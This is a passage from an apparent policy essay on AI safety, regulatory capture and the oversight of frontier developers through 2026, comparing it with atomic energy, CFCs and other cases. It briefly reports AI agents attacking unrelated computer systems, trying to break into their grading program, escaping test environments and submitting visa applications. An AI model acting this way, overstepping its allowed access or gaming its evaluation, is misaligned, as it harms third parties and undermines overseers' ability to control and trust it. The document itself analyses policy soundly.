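3. A country that is well ahead can take time to make its systems safe, whereas one in a close race cannot.
4. Democracies should therefore build advanced AI first and protect their lead.

The third step supports spending on safety. It also supports guarding models against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards and a stolen model would shorten the lead. The first two steps support putting AI into the armed forces quickly, because a lead that exists only in a laboratory does not deter anyone. A politician can therefore accept the whole argument but fund only part of it.

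The two halves conflict over how to use the lead. Suppose that American developers are nine months ahead and that careful testing of the next model would take three months. A safety researcher may see time for such testing as the reason to have a lead, while an official told to maintain the largest possible advantage will see the testing as losing a third of it. Trump's memorandum calls for a "decisive and enduring" advantage, which leaves little room for giving up part of the lead for the sake of caution.

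Trump also ordered safety measures: plans for a test range for national-security uses of AI, common methods for testing systems, and help for companies in protecting their models. He specified no sum of money for these measures, and the test range depends on funding from Congress.

The second step of the argument is also open to question, because a democracy can use AI against its own citizens, as Amodei's limit on surveillance implied. Critics of the third step point out that a rival will probably hurry if it sees the leader arming. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs and built more of them. Still, if China's government would press ahead whatever the United States did, giving up the lead would not make anyone safer. Nobody outside that government knows how it would respond, and its response probably depends on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

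### Should security agencies oversee AI?

Security agencies have information that AI companies cannot easily get. American law has restricted information on nuclear weapon design since 1946, so most companies cannot tell whether a model's answer about building a bomb is correct. Anthropic therefore asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to test Claude. The two then built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or medicine. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had sorted 96 per cent of test conversations correctly.

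These agencies also have secure laboratories, and authority that a small standards body lacks. Companies may tell an intelligence agency about a weakness that they would not want to publish. Anthropic conceded when it rewrote its scaling policy that no company can reliably protect its models from hackers working for powerful governments without outside help. An advocate of AI safety who believes that disaster could come within a few years may reasonably decide that an ally's large budget matters more than its flaws.

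Secrecy makes it hard to know whether the tests are any good. Academics could dispute CAISI's figures on DeepSeek only because it published them. Researchers who want to see a classified result need a clearance, and the government's power to withdraw it can discourage dissent, as it did among the atomic scientists.

Security agencies also tend to look for enemies. They are well suited to assessing whether a terrorist could use a model to make a virus, but less suited to assessing whether their own government might misuse it or whether a model built by a loyal American company might escape human control. Britain's AI Security Institute is a security body that works on loss of control, but it belongs to the technology ministry and does not buy weapons. The Pentagon evaluates AI systems and is also one of their largest potential customers. Its officials will tend to treat delay as a danger in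 itself.

Independent evaluators may be too lenient with the companies they depend on. A military agency can be very strict about whether a system obeys orders but give little thought to what happens if every country deploys such systems quickly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If the new term covers every chatbot the government buys, officials will need a different term for the far more capable machines that Bostrom warned about in *Superintelligence*.

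On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office and a former Silicon Valley investor

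They report to Trump and Wiles. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Much of its work builds on a voluntary safety accord that leading AI executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can work almost as well as government oversight, because directors who ignore them could face trouble under securities law.

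The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third area could include the movement's original concern, but the report could also treat it mainly as a question of which company to blame when something goes wrong. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

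Its members disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi describes Bessent as favouring some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor said everyone agreed that "we need to win".

The most concrete plan so far is a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, security breaches and other failures. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not say what the penalty would be. The Force cannot impose fines, but its members run agencies with their own legal powers and very large budgets. The Pentagon had already shown that it could punish a company by refusing to buy from it.

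Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic earlier in the year, is responsible for building the reporting system. A good reporting system depends on companies admitting mistakes early, as airlines do, and they will be slower to do so if the official who receives a report can also use it against them in a contract dispute.

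## AI regulation and the charge of regulatory capture

The White House accord that the Super Intelligence Force inherited leaves AI companies largely to police themselves. Some critics take this as proof that the industry has captured its regulators before Congress has written any rules. Others accuse the same companies of wanting too much regulation.

Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the technology's dangers to bring about heavy rules that would burden smaller rivals. Suppose every developer had to buy a $5 million safety audit each year. Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 per cent of its annual revenue on the audit, based on its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. Other critics say the companies want light rules and use money, access and expertise to weaken any that would bind them. Companies may also ask Congress to pre-empt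 state laws, or override them with a federal one.

If companies want heavy regulation, they can use AI safety warnings as a pretext for it, but if they want light regulation, AI safety is one of the causes they have to defeat.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) sets a fairly demanding test for capture, under which a policy must both harm the public interest and result from industry influence. A law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it doesn't harm the public interest.

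Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said developers had not yet made a business out of AI, which is no longer true. The other thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps most newcomers out.

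Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or offered their own practices as a model for the law. One interviewee thought that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already did, because it would pay little extra while its competitors had to catch up. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in 10.

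The same former staffer also complained that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do. This complaint might have sounded familiar to the atomic scientists. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the knowledge gap between companies and officials as one reason AI is prone to capture, along with rapid change and the concentration of resources in a few companies.

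Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. But the group was small, Wei and colleagues found its members partly through people they knew, and no law on general-purpose AI was in force at the time. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a particular law harmed the public.

### Counting capture in the news

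In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a much harsher conclusion and called on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Members of their discussion group supplied 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

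There were 249 instances, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These findings support the complaint about weak rules much more than the one about heavy rules.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. The choice of articles also strongly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the group's own articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones.

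Birhane and colleagues use a much broader definition of capture than Wei and colleagues. They count breaking copyright or privacy law as a mechanism of capture, although a company can break a law without influencing anyone who writes or enforces it. Their study is useful as a list of things to look for, but they acknowledge that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

### What companies supported and opposed

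The best evidence that a developer wanted strict regulation is the May 2023 testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, suspected that he wanted to shut them out, although he said the rules should not slow down small companies. Congress never created the agency. OpenAI had also tried to soften European rules that were already on their way. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the year before against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk.

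European companies lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. Two experts told Wei and colleagues that he had pressed for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. Birhane and colleagues add that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped draft, grew weaker with each version until its protections for human rights became optional.

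California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. These burdens would have fallen on the largest companies. If those companies had wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors, they could have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of a proposed new state agency. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

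In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish the kind of safety policies that several already had. This is close to what the former staffer had predicted, but the law also stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice when money is short.

New York offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. This fits the charge of capture fairly well, but the changes also brought the law close to California's, and a governor might reasonably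 want developers to face similar rules in both states.

Companies have argued for pre-empting state AI laws on the grounds that rules should be uniform, much as Harvard did during the fight over the gene-splicing bills that Congress never passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, although Birhane and colleagues describe his order as a ban on state regulation. A 2026 White House proposal called for Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July 2026.

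A single federal standard could protect people better than fifty different ones if it were at least as strict. Pre-emption looks much more like capture when Congress removes the state rules and puts little in their place.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In mid-September 2026 the head of a leading developer asked for something much stricter than a published policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The agents had also tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but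 Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might take over computers across the internet.

He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
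3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei dismissed earlier calls for a pause, such as the one in 2023, because he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are advanced enough that researchers can see what goes wrong.

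The second step runs into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements, and would have good reason to if no company dared to slow down alone. But an exemption could also protect a cartel. If five companies agreed to wait three months before training larger models, they would all save money and none would lose customers to the others. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies had agreed for safety or profit. The exemption would be safer if a public body had to approve each agreement, publish it and end it when the reason for it no longer applied.

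Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could help keep the leader in front. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, the company that is improving fastest also has the most to lose from a speed limit, which might barely affect small developers whose models cannot yet build their successors.

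In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. The first three would add little burden for Anthropic, which already did some version of each, but the speed limits could burden it heavily.

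### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump met AI executives at the White House. He signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and the heads of Google and the chip maker Nvidia. The document was two pages long, including a page for signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

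*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's wording. Each company promises four layers of control.

1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They look for dangers involving cyber-attacks, biology and chemicals, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
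2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer matters most because only it brings in anyone from outside. But each company finds its own auditor, and the accord has no test of independence like the one in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is a good one, even though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

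If a company breaks its promise under the accord, its own board committee is supposed to correct the breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Trump mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. He also listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The accord itself has no penalty for a company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one, though the commission or the company's shareholders might still take it to court.

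According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI or require them to stop. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

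Trump hardly needed persuading, which weakens the charge that the companies had captured the White House. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle a technology in which America was "leading by a lot". At least one signatory also wanted stricter rules than the government would give it. Amodei left the meeting still talking about "very real risks", and two months later he was asking for a law. The president's own beliefs about growth and China explain the accord's weakness about as well as industry pressure does.

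### Binding laws in the states and Europe

Developers do face some binding rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

| | In force | Main duties | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an internal checking team and a board committee | An auditor or evaluator that the company finds |
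| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| **European Union, AI Act** | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

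The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the earlier example, with sales of $20 million, would be exempt from them. This threshold is strong evidence against the idea that large companies obtained these laws to crush start-ups.

The penalties vary widely. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For Anthropic, 3 per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion. A $1 million fine probably matters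 less to a company of that size than the embarrassment of breaking the law.

The Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, even the strictest of these laws would not apply to the stage of development that worries Amodei most. The White House accord does cover training, but unlike the Commission, its signatories cannot impose fines.

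### Campaign money

Companies also spend money to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025. It raised about $125 million that year, and its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups.

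On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount in its first months. These are early figures, not totals for the 2026 campaign.

The industry's campaign money did not decide the outcome. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that industry groups had done poorly in the midterm elections, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The size of an industry's campaign fund is evidence of what it wants, but does not always predict the result.

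The spending also makes it harder to contrast industry with its critics, because a frontier developer was paying for much of the campaign to regulate frontier developers. The size of the donation does not show whether the company was using its wealth for the cause it came from, as Public First's supporters may believe, or whether the market leader was buying the rules it prefers, as its opponents believe.

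### Are the fears a corporate plot?

By autumn 2026 many commentators were saying that AI companies talked about extinction to raise their share prices, distract people from present harms or obtain helpful regulation. In October Scott Alexander, a blogger long sympathetic to AI safety, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that all of these stories were "clearly false".

His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement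 not to criticise it, although refusing might have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried. But LeCun now runs an AI company, so his example does little to support the theory that companies spread the fear for profit.

Alexander also argues that the fears came before the companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated at length with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with superhuman AI. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

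These arguments refute the claim that companies invented the fears. Alexander also thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and telling customers that a product might kill everyone is an unusual way to sell it. His evidence is much stronger for Amodei than for the industry. Brockman, by Hedley's account, cared more about winning, and he later helped pay for the campaign against state regulation.

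Amodei's sincerity does not rule out capture either. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why laws against selling alcohol on Sundays lasted so long in parts of the American South. Baptists sincerely supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling illegal drink while the shops were closed. One expert who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought something similar could happen in AI, where self-interested companies might co-opt the position of those that genuinely wanted regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that when companies shape rules to suit themselves, the process "need not be a corrupt one".

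A founder can also be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, supporting a rule on principle while profiting from it. Amodei may sincerely believe that a careful company should lead, which would make it easy for him to see a rule that preserves Anthropic's lead as good for everyone. The public could then end up with the wrong rule even if he is honest.

But a company can profit from a rule without having captured the people who wrote it. Airlines gain when strict inspections make people less afraid to fly, and passengers gain too. To show that a company had captured AI policy, a critic would need to find a change the company asked for, show that officials made it because of that request, and explain how it harmed the public. Among the American laws, New York's comes closest to meeting this test because legislators dropped a ban on dangerous releases, but that change weakened the rules. There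 is still no comparable example to support the charge that companies use safety to shut out rivals. A federal speed limit on AI development could provide one if Congress let the leading developers write its exceptions.

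## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Comparing nine cases is cruder than tracing one change in one rule, but it may show which institutional features recur when reformers lose their goals. Six seem worth checking: dependence on one funder, an incumbent's control of access, its control of definitions and measures, commitments that no outsider can enforce, careers that depend on the incumbent, and a foreign rival that makes delay look dangerous.

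| Case | One funder | Access | Definitions | Unenforceable promises | Careers | Foreign rival | What became of the main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic energy** | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | No international control |
| **Safer cigarette** | Little | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Little | No gain in health |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Strong | Little | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Mostly achieved for research, not for companies |
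| **Space settlement** | Strong | Strong | Little | None made | Some | Strong | No settlement |
| **Nanotechnology** | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Little | Some | No federal money for molecular machines |
| **AI companies** | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Great influence, weaker promise to pause |
| **AI safety research** | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Little | Useful methods, main problem unsolved |
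| **AI in national security** | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Testing survived, limits on use weakened |
| **AI regulation** | Little | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Some binding laws, no limit on speed |

These ratings are rough, and a historian of any one case might move several of them by a step. Even so, no feature is strong in all nine cases, and the number of strong features does not predict who lost. The safer cigarette has only two strong features and one of the worst results. Recombinant DNA has four, yet the scientists who called for the pause got most of what they asked for.

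### Money and access

Depending on one funder did the most damage when the funder's goals differed from those of the people it funded. After 1946 the American government wanted physicists but not disarmament, and in the 1980s it wanted missile defence but not lunar mines. Officials could fund the parts of an agenda they liked without having to argue against the rest. The biologists of the 1970s also depended heavily on one agency, the NIH, but it wanted roughly what they did. Public money did not protect the scientists looking for a safer cigarette.

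Control of access is strong in six of the nine cases, more than any other feature. An incumbent that decides who may see the evidence can reward patience and punish criticism without answering it. The biologists of the 1970s ran their own laboratories and could study the hazards without anyone's permission, which may partly explain why they did better than the other early movements. But control of access cannot explain why the tar rating failed. Although the tobacco companies largely controlled who could design and sell a new cigarette, anyone could buy a packet and test it.

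### Definitions and promises

Whoever defines a goal can make it easy to meet. This hurt Drexler but helped the biologists at Asilomar, who defined the problem as laboratory safety. Incumbents can also lose this power by neglecting it. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers developed the field instead, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders, according to Open Philanthropy. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools required such a course, and many taught from the newcomers' books. Outside evaluators might do something similar for AI safety if they develop good standards before the companies do. But redefinition does not explain every failure, since the advocates of space settlement failed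 without anyone redefining their goal.

If no outsider can enforce a company's promise, the company decides whether to keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's promise to pause is the clearest example. But most biotechnology companies apparently followed the NIH's voluntary guidelines, probably because complying cost them little. A binding law is no guarantee either. The atomic scientists won one in 1946, and the government later used it against Oppenheimer.

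### Careers and foreign rivals

Working for an incumbent may change people's views, but the balance of opinion in an organisation can also shift because people leave. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it should stop training larger models. If 15 of them leave, the share who hold that view falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent (5 of 85). After leaving Anthropic, Coxon described a milder effect to *Time*, saying that colleagues had become resigned to the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

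Careers explain little about nanotechnology, where the incumbents kept Drexler's circle out instead of hiring its members. The gene splicers' careers also don't fully explain why the DNA rules were loosened, since infectious disease specialists with less at stake largely agreed with the gene splicers.

A foreign rival shifts the burden of proof onto those who want safety measures. Officials ask whether safety is worth the lead they may lose, rather than whether a weapon or a model is safe enough. This shift helped defeat international control of the bomb, and it now weakens proposals to slow AI. Critics most often mistake this feature for an excuse, but some rivals are real. Stalin was building a bomb whatever the American scientists said. Cigarette companies, however, kept selling "light" brands without any foreign rival.

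### Why these cases cannot show what causes capture

Critics have presented most of these cases as stories of capture, so the cases are a poor sample for finding out what causes it. Suppose that seven of nine absorbed movements had depended on a single funder, and so had 31 of 40 movements that kept their goals. The share would be about 78 per cent in both groups, so dependence on a single funder would not explain why some movements were absorbed. Most books about co-optation leave out the movements that kept their goals. Gamson's sample, which he did not choose by outcome, contained few cases of pure co-optation.

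The nine cases also count as fewer than nine pieces of evidence, because the four from AI involve many of the same people and companies and are still unfolding. And knowing that a movement failed makes it easier to notice a sponsor's influence than the times the sponsor did not interfere.

Adding cases in which reformers did better does not solve this problem, since somebody has to choose those too. But one good counterexample can disprove the claim that a feature always leads to absorption, and two such cases are especially useful here.

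### How scientists won limits on CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays because they were cheap and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from these gases could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. DuPont officials promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while asking politicians to wait two or three years for better science. In 1980 the company helped organise an industry group to resist wider regulation. When political pressure eased soon afterwards, DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

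British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and its environmental manager expected strict American rules. The company also had commercial reasons to change its position. CFCs were no longer very profitable, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. But customers would not pay those prices while the old gases were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. DuPont (1986) estimated that, with the right incentives, alternatives could be available in volume within about five years.

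Foreign competition made DuPont want regulation to be international. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of an earlier American ban on CFCs in most aerosols, while European companies went on selling. DuPont would support a treaty only if it gave the Europeans no advantage.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required developed countries to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* quotes an environmental lawyer as saying that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." In 1990 governments agreed to end production. By 2018 the treaty had halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting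 substances* (2018).

In Gamson's terms this is close to a full response, even though DuPont, the main incumbent, took part and stood to gain. DuPont did not control what followed. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell. The treaty was also easy to tighten. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* explains that the treaty's members can speed up the schedules without ratifying a new agreement, and that they have done so six times. DuPont also could not keep the evidence to itself, because other scientists could measure the atmosphere without its permission.

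The same treaty was much less successful with methyl bromide, a chemical used mainly to grow strawberries and tomatoes. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) finds that American growers and producers opposed a ban because they expected to lose money. The United States threatened to leave the treaty in 2003 and delayed the phase-out well beyond its 2005 deadline. A CFC user who wanted an exemption had to show that society needed the product, whereas growers could cite the effect on their own market position. Industry experts sat on the treaty's technical panels in both cases, so their presence cannot explain the difference. Profit explains it better, although scientists also disagreed more about the alternatives to methyl bromide.

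This comparison is stronger evidence than most, because the treaty and the main government were the same in both cases. It is discouraging for AI. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* points out that CFCs were one chemical among many for their makers. Advanced AI, however, is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was talking of a $30 trillion market before it sold shares. Nobody yet sells a substitute for advanced AI that people know how to control. Some developers may profit from rules on audits or security, and reformers could look for allies among them. A limit on the speed of development would be more like the methyl bromide ban for any company that expected to lose by it.

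### The Horowitz Report

In the 1970s, business patrons funded conservative law firms to counter the liberal groups that were winning cases in American courts. According to the Claremont Review of Books, in a review of a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, these firms wrote briefs mainly in cases that interested their patrons. Open Philanthropy adds that local businessmen tended to abandon their free-market principles when government action helped their own companies.

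In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, the conservative lawyer Michael Horowitz argued that dependence on business made the movement's ideas incoherent and deprived it of the moral high ground. He wanted it to attract idealistic young lawyers, compete with liberals in the universities and accept that results might take decades. He persuaded several conservative foundations, which cut funding for the work he had criticised. By the 1990s they were supporting new organisations such as the Institute for Justice, which defended African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers against licensing rules. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* quotes Teles's description of "a shift in power from the movement's material base" to people who cared mainly about ideas.

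The new firms won important Supreme Court cases, and the old ones had no comparable record. But distance from business was only one of the changes. *The Rise of Libertarian and Conservative Public Interest Law* also credits what the founders learned from liberal law firms, and the Reagan administration gave jobs to many young conservatives. The movement still depended on rich donors. A few foundations paid for much of it, and one of them, the Olin Foundation, was by far the largest funder of its most successful academic branch. Those donors shared the movement's long-term aims, which probably mattered more than their number.

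The movement's goals also changed. Its first firms wanted judges to show restraint, while later firms asked judges to strike down more laws. Measured against its position in 1975, the movement arguably gave up a central principle, though no incumbent forced it to. Independence can leave a movement free to revise its goals, but it doesn't ensure that the original goals survive.

### Which features matter most for AI safety?

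AI safety most clearly shares with the earlier cases the problems of access, definitions, unenforceable promises and careers. Access may be the most serious, because scientists found the ozone hole by studying an atmosphere open to outsiders, and AI has nothing comparable. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see how advanced it is.

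The most obvious difference is that two of the main incumbents in AI grew out of the safety movement. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the danger of smoking, whereas Bengio told diplomats in September 2026 that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Because of this candour, reformers don't have to spend years arguing that the danger is real, and employees can hold their leaders to what they have said. It also makes the companies harder to oppose, since an executive can answer almost any critic by agreeing that the problem is serious.

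A company can be candid about risks without committing itself to act on them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. DuPont made a similar promise in the 1970s and acted on it in 1988, when the evidence was much stronger and the company had substitutes to sell. Both promises left the company to judge when the evidence was good enough.

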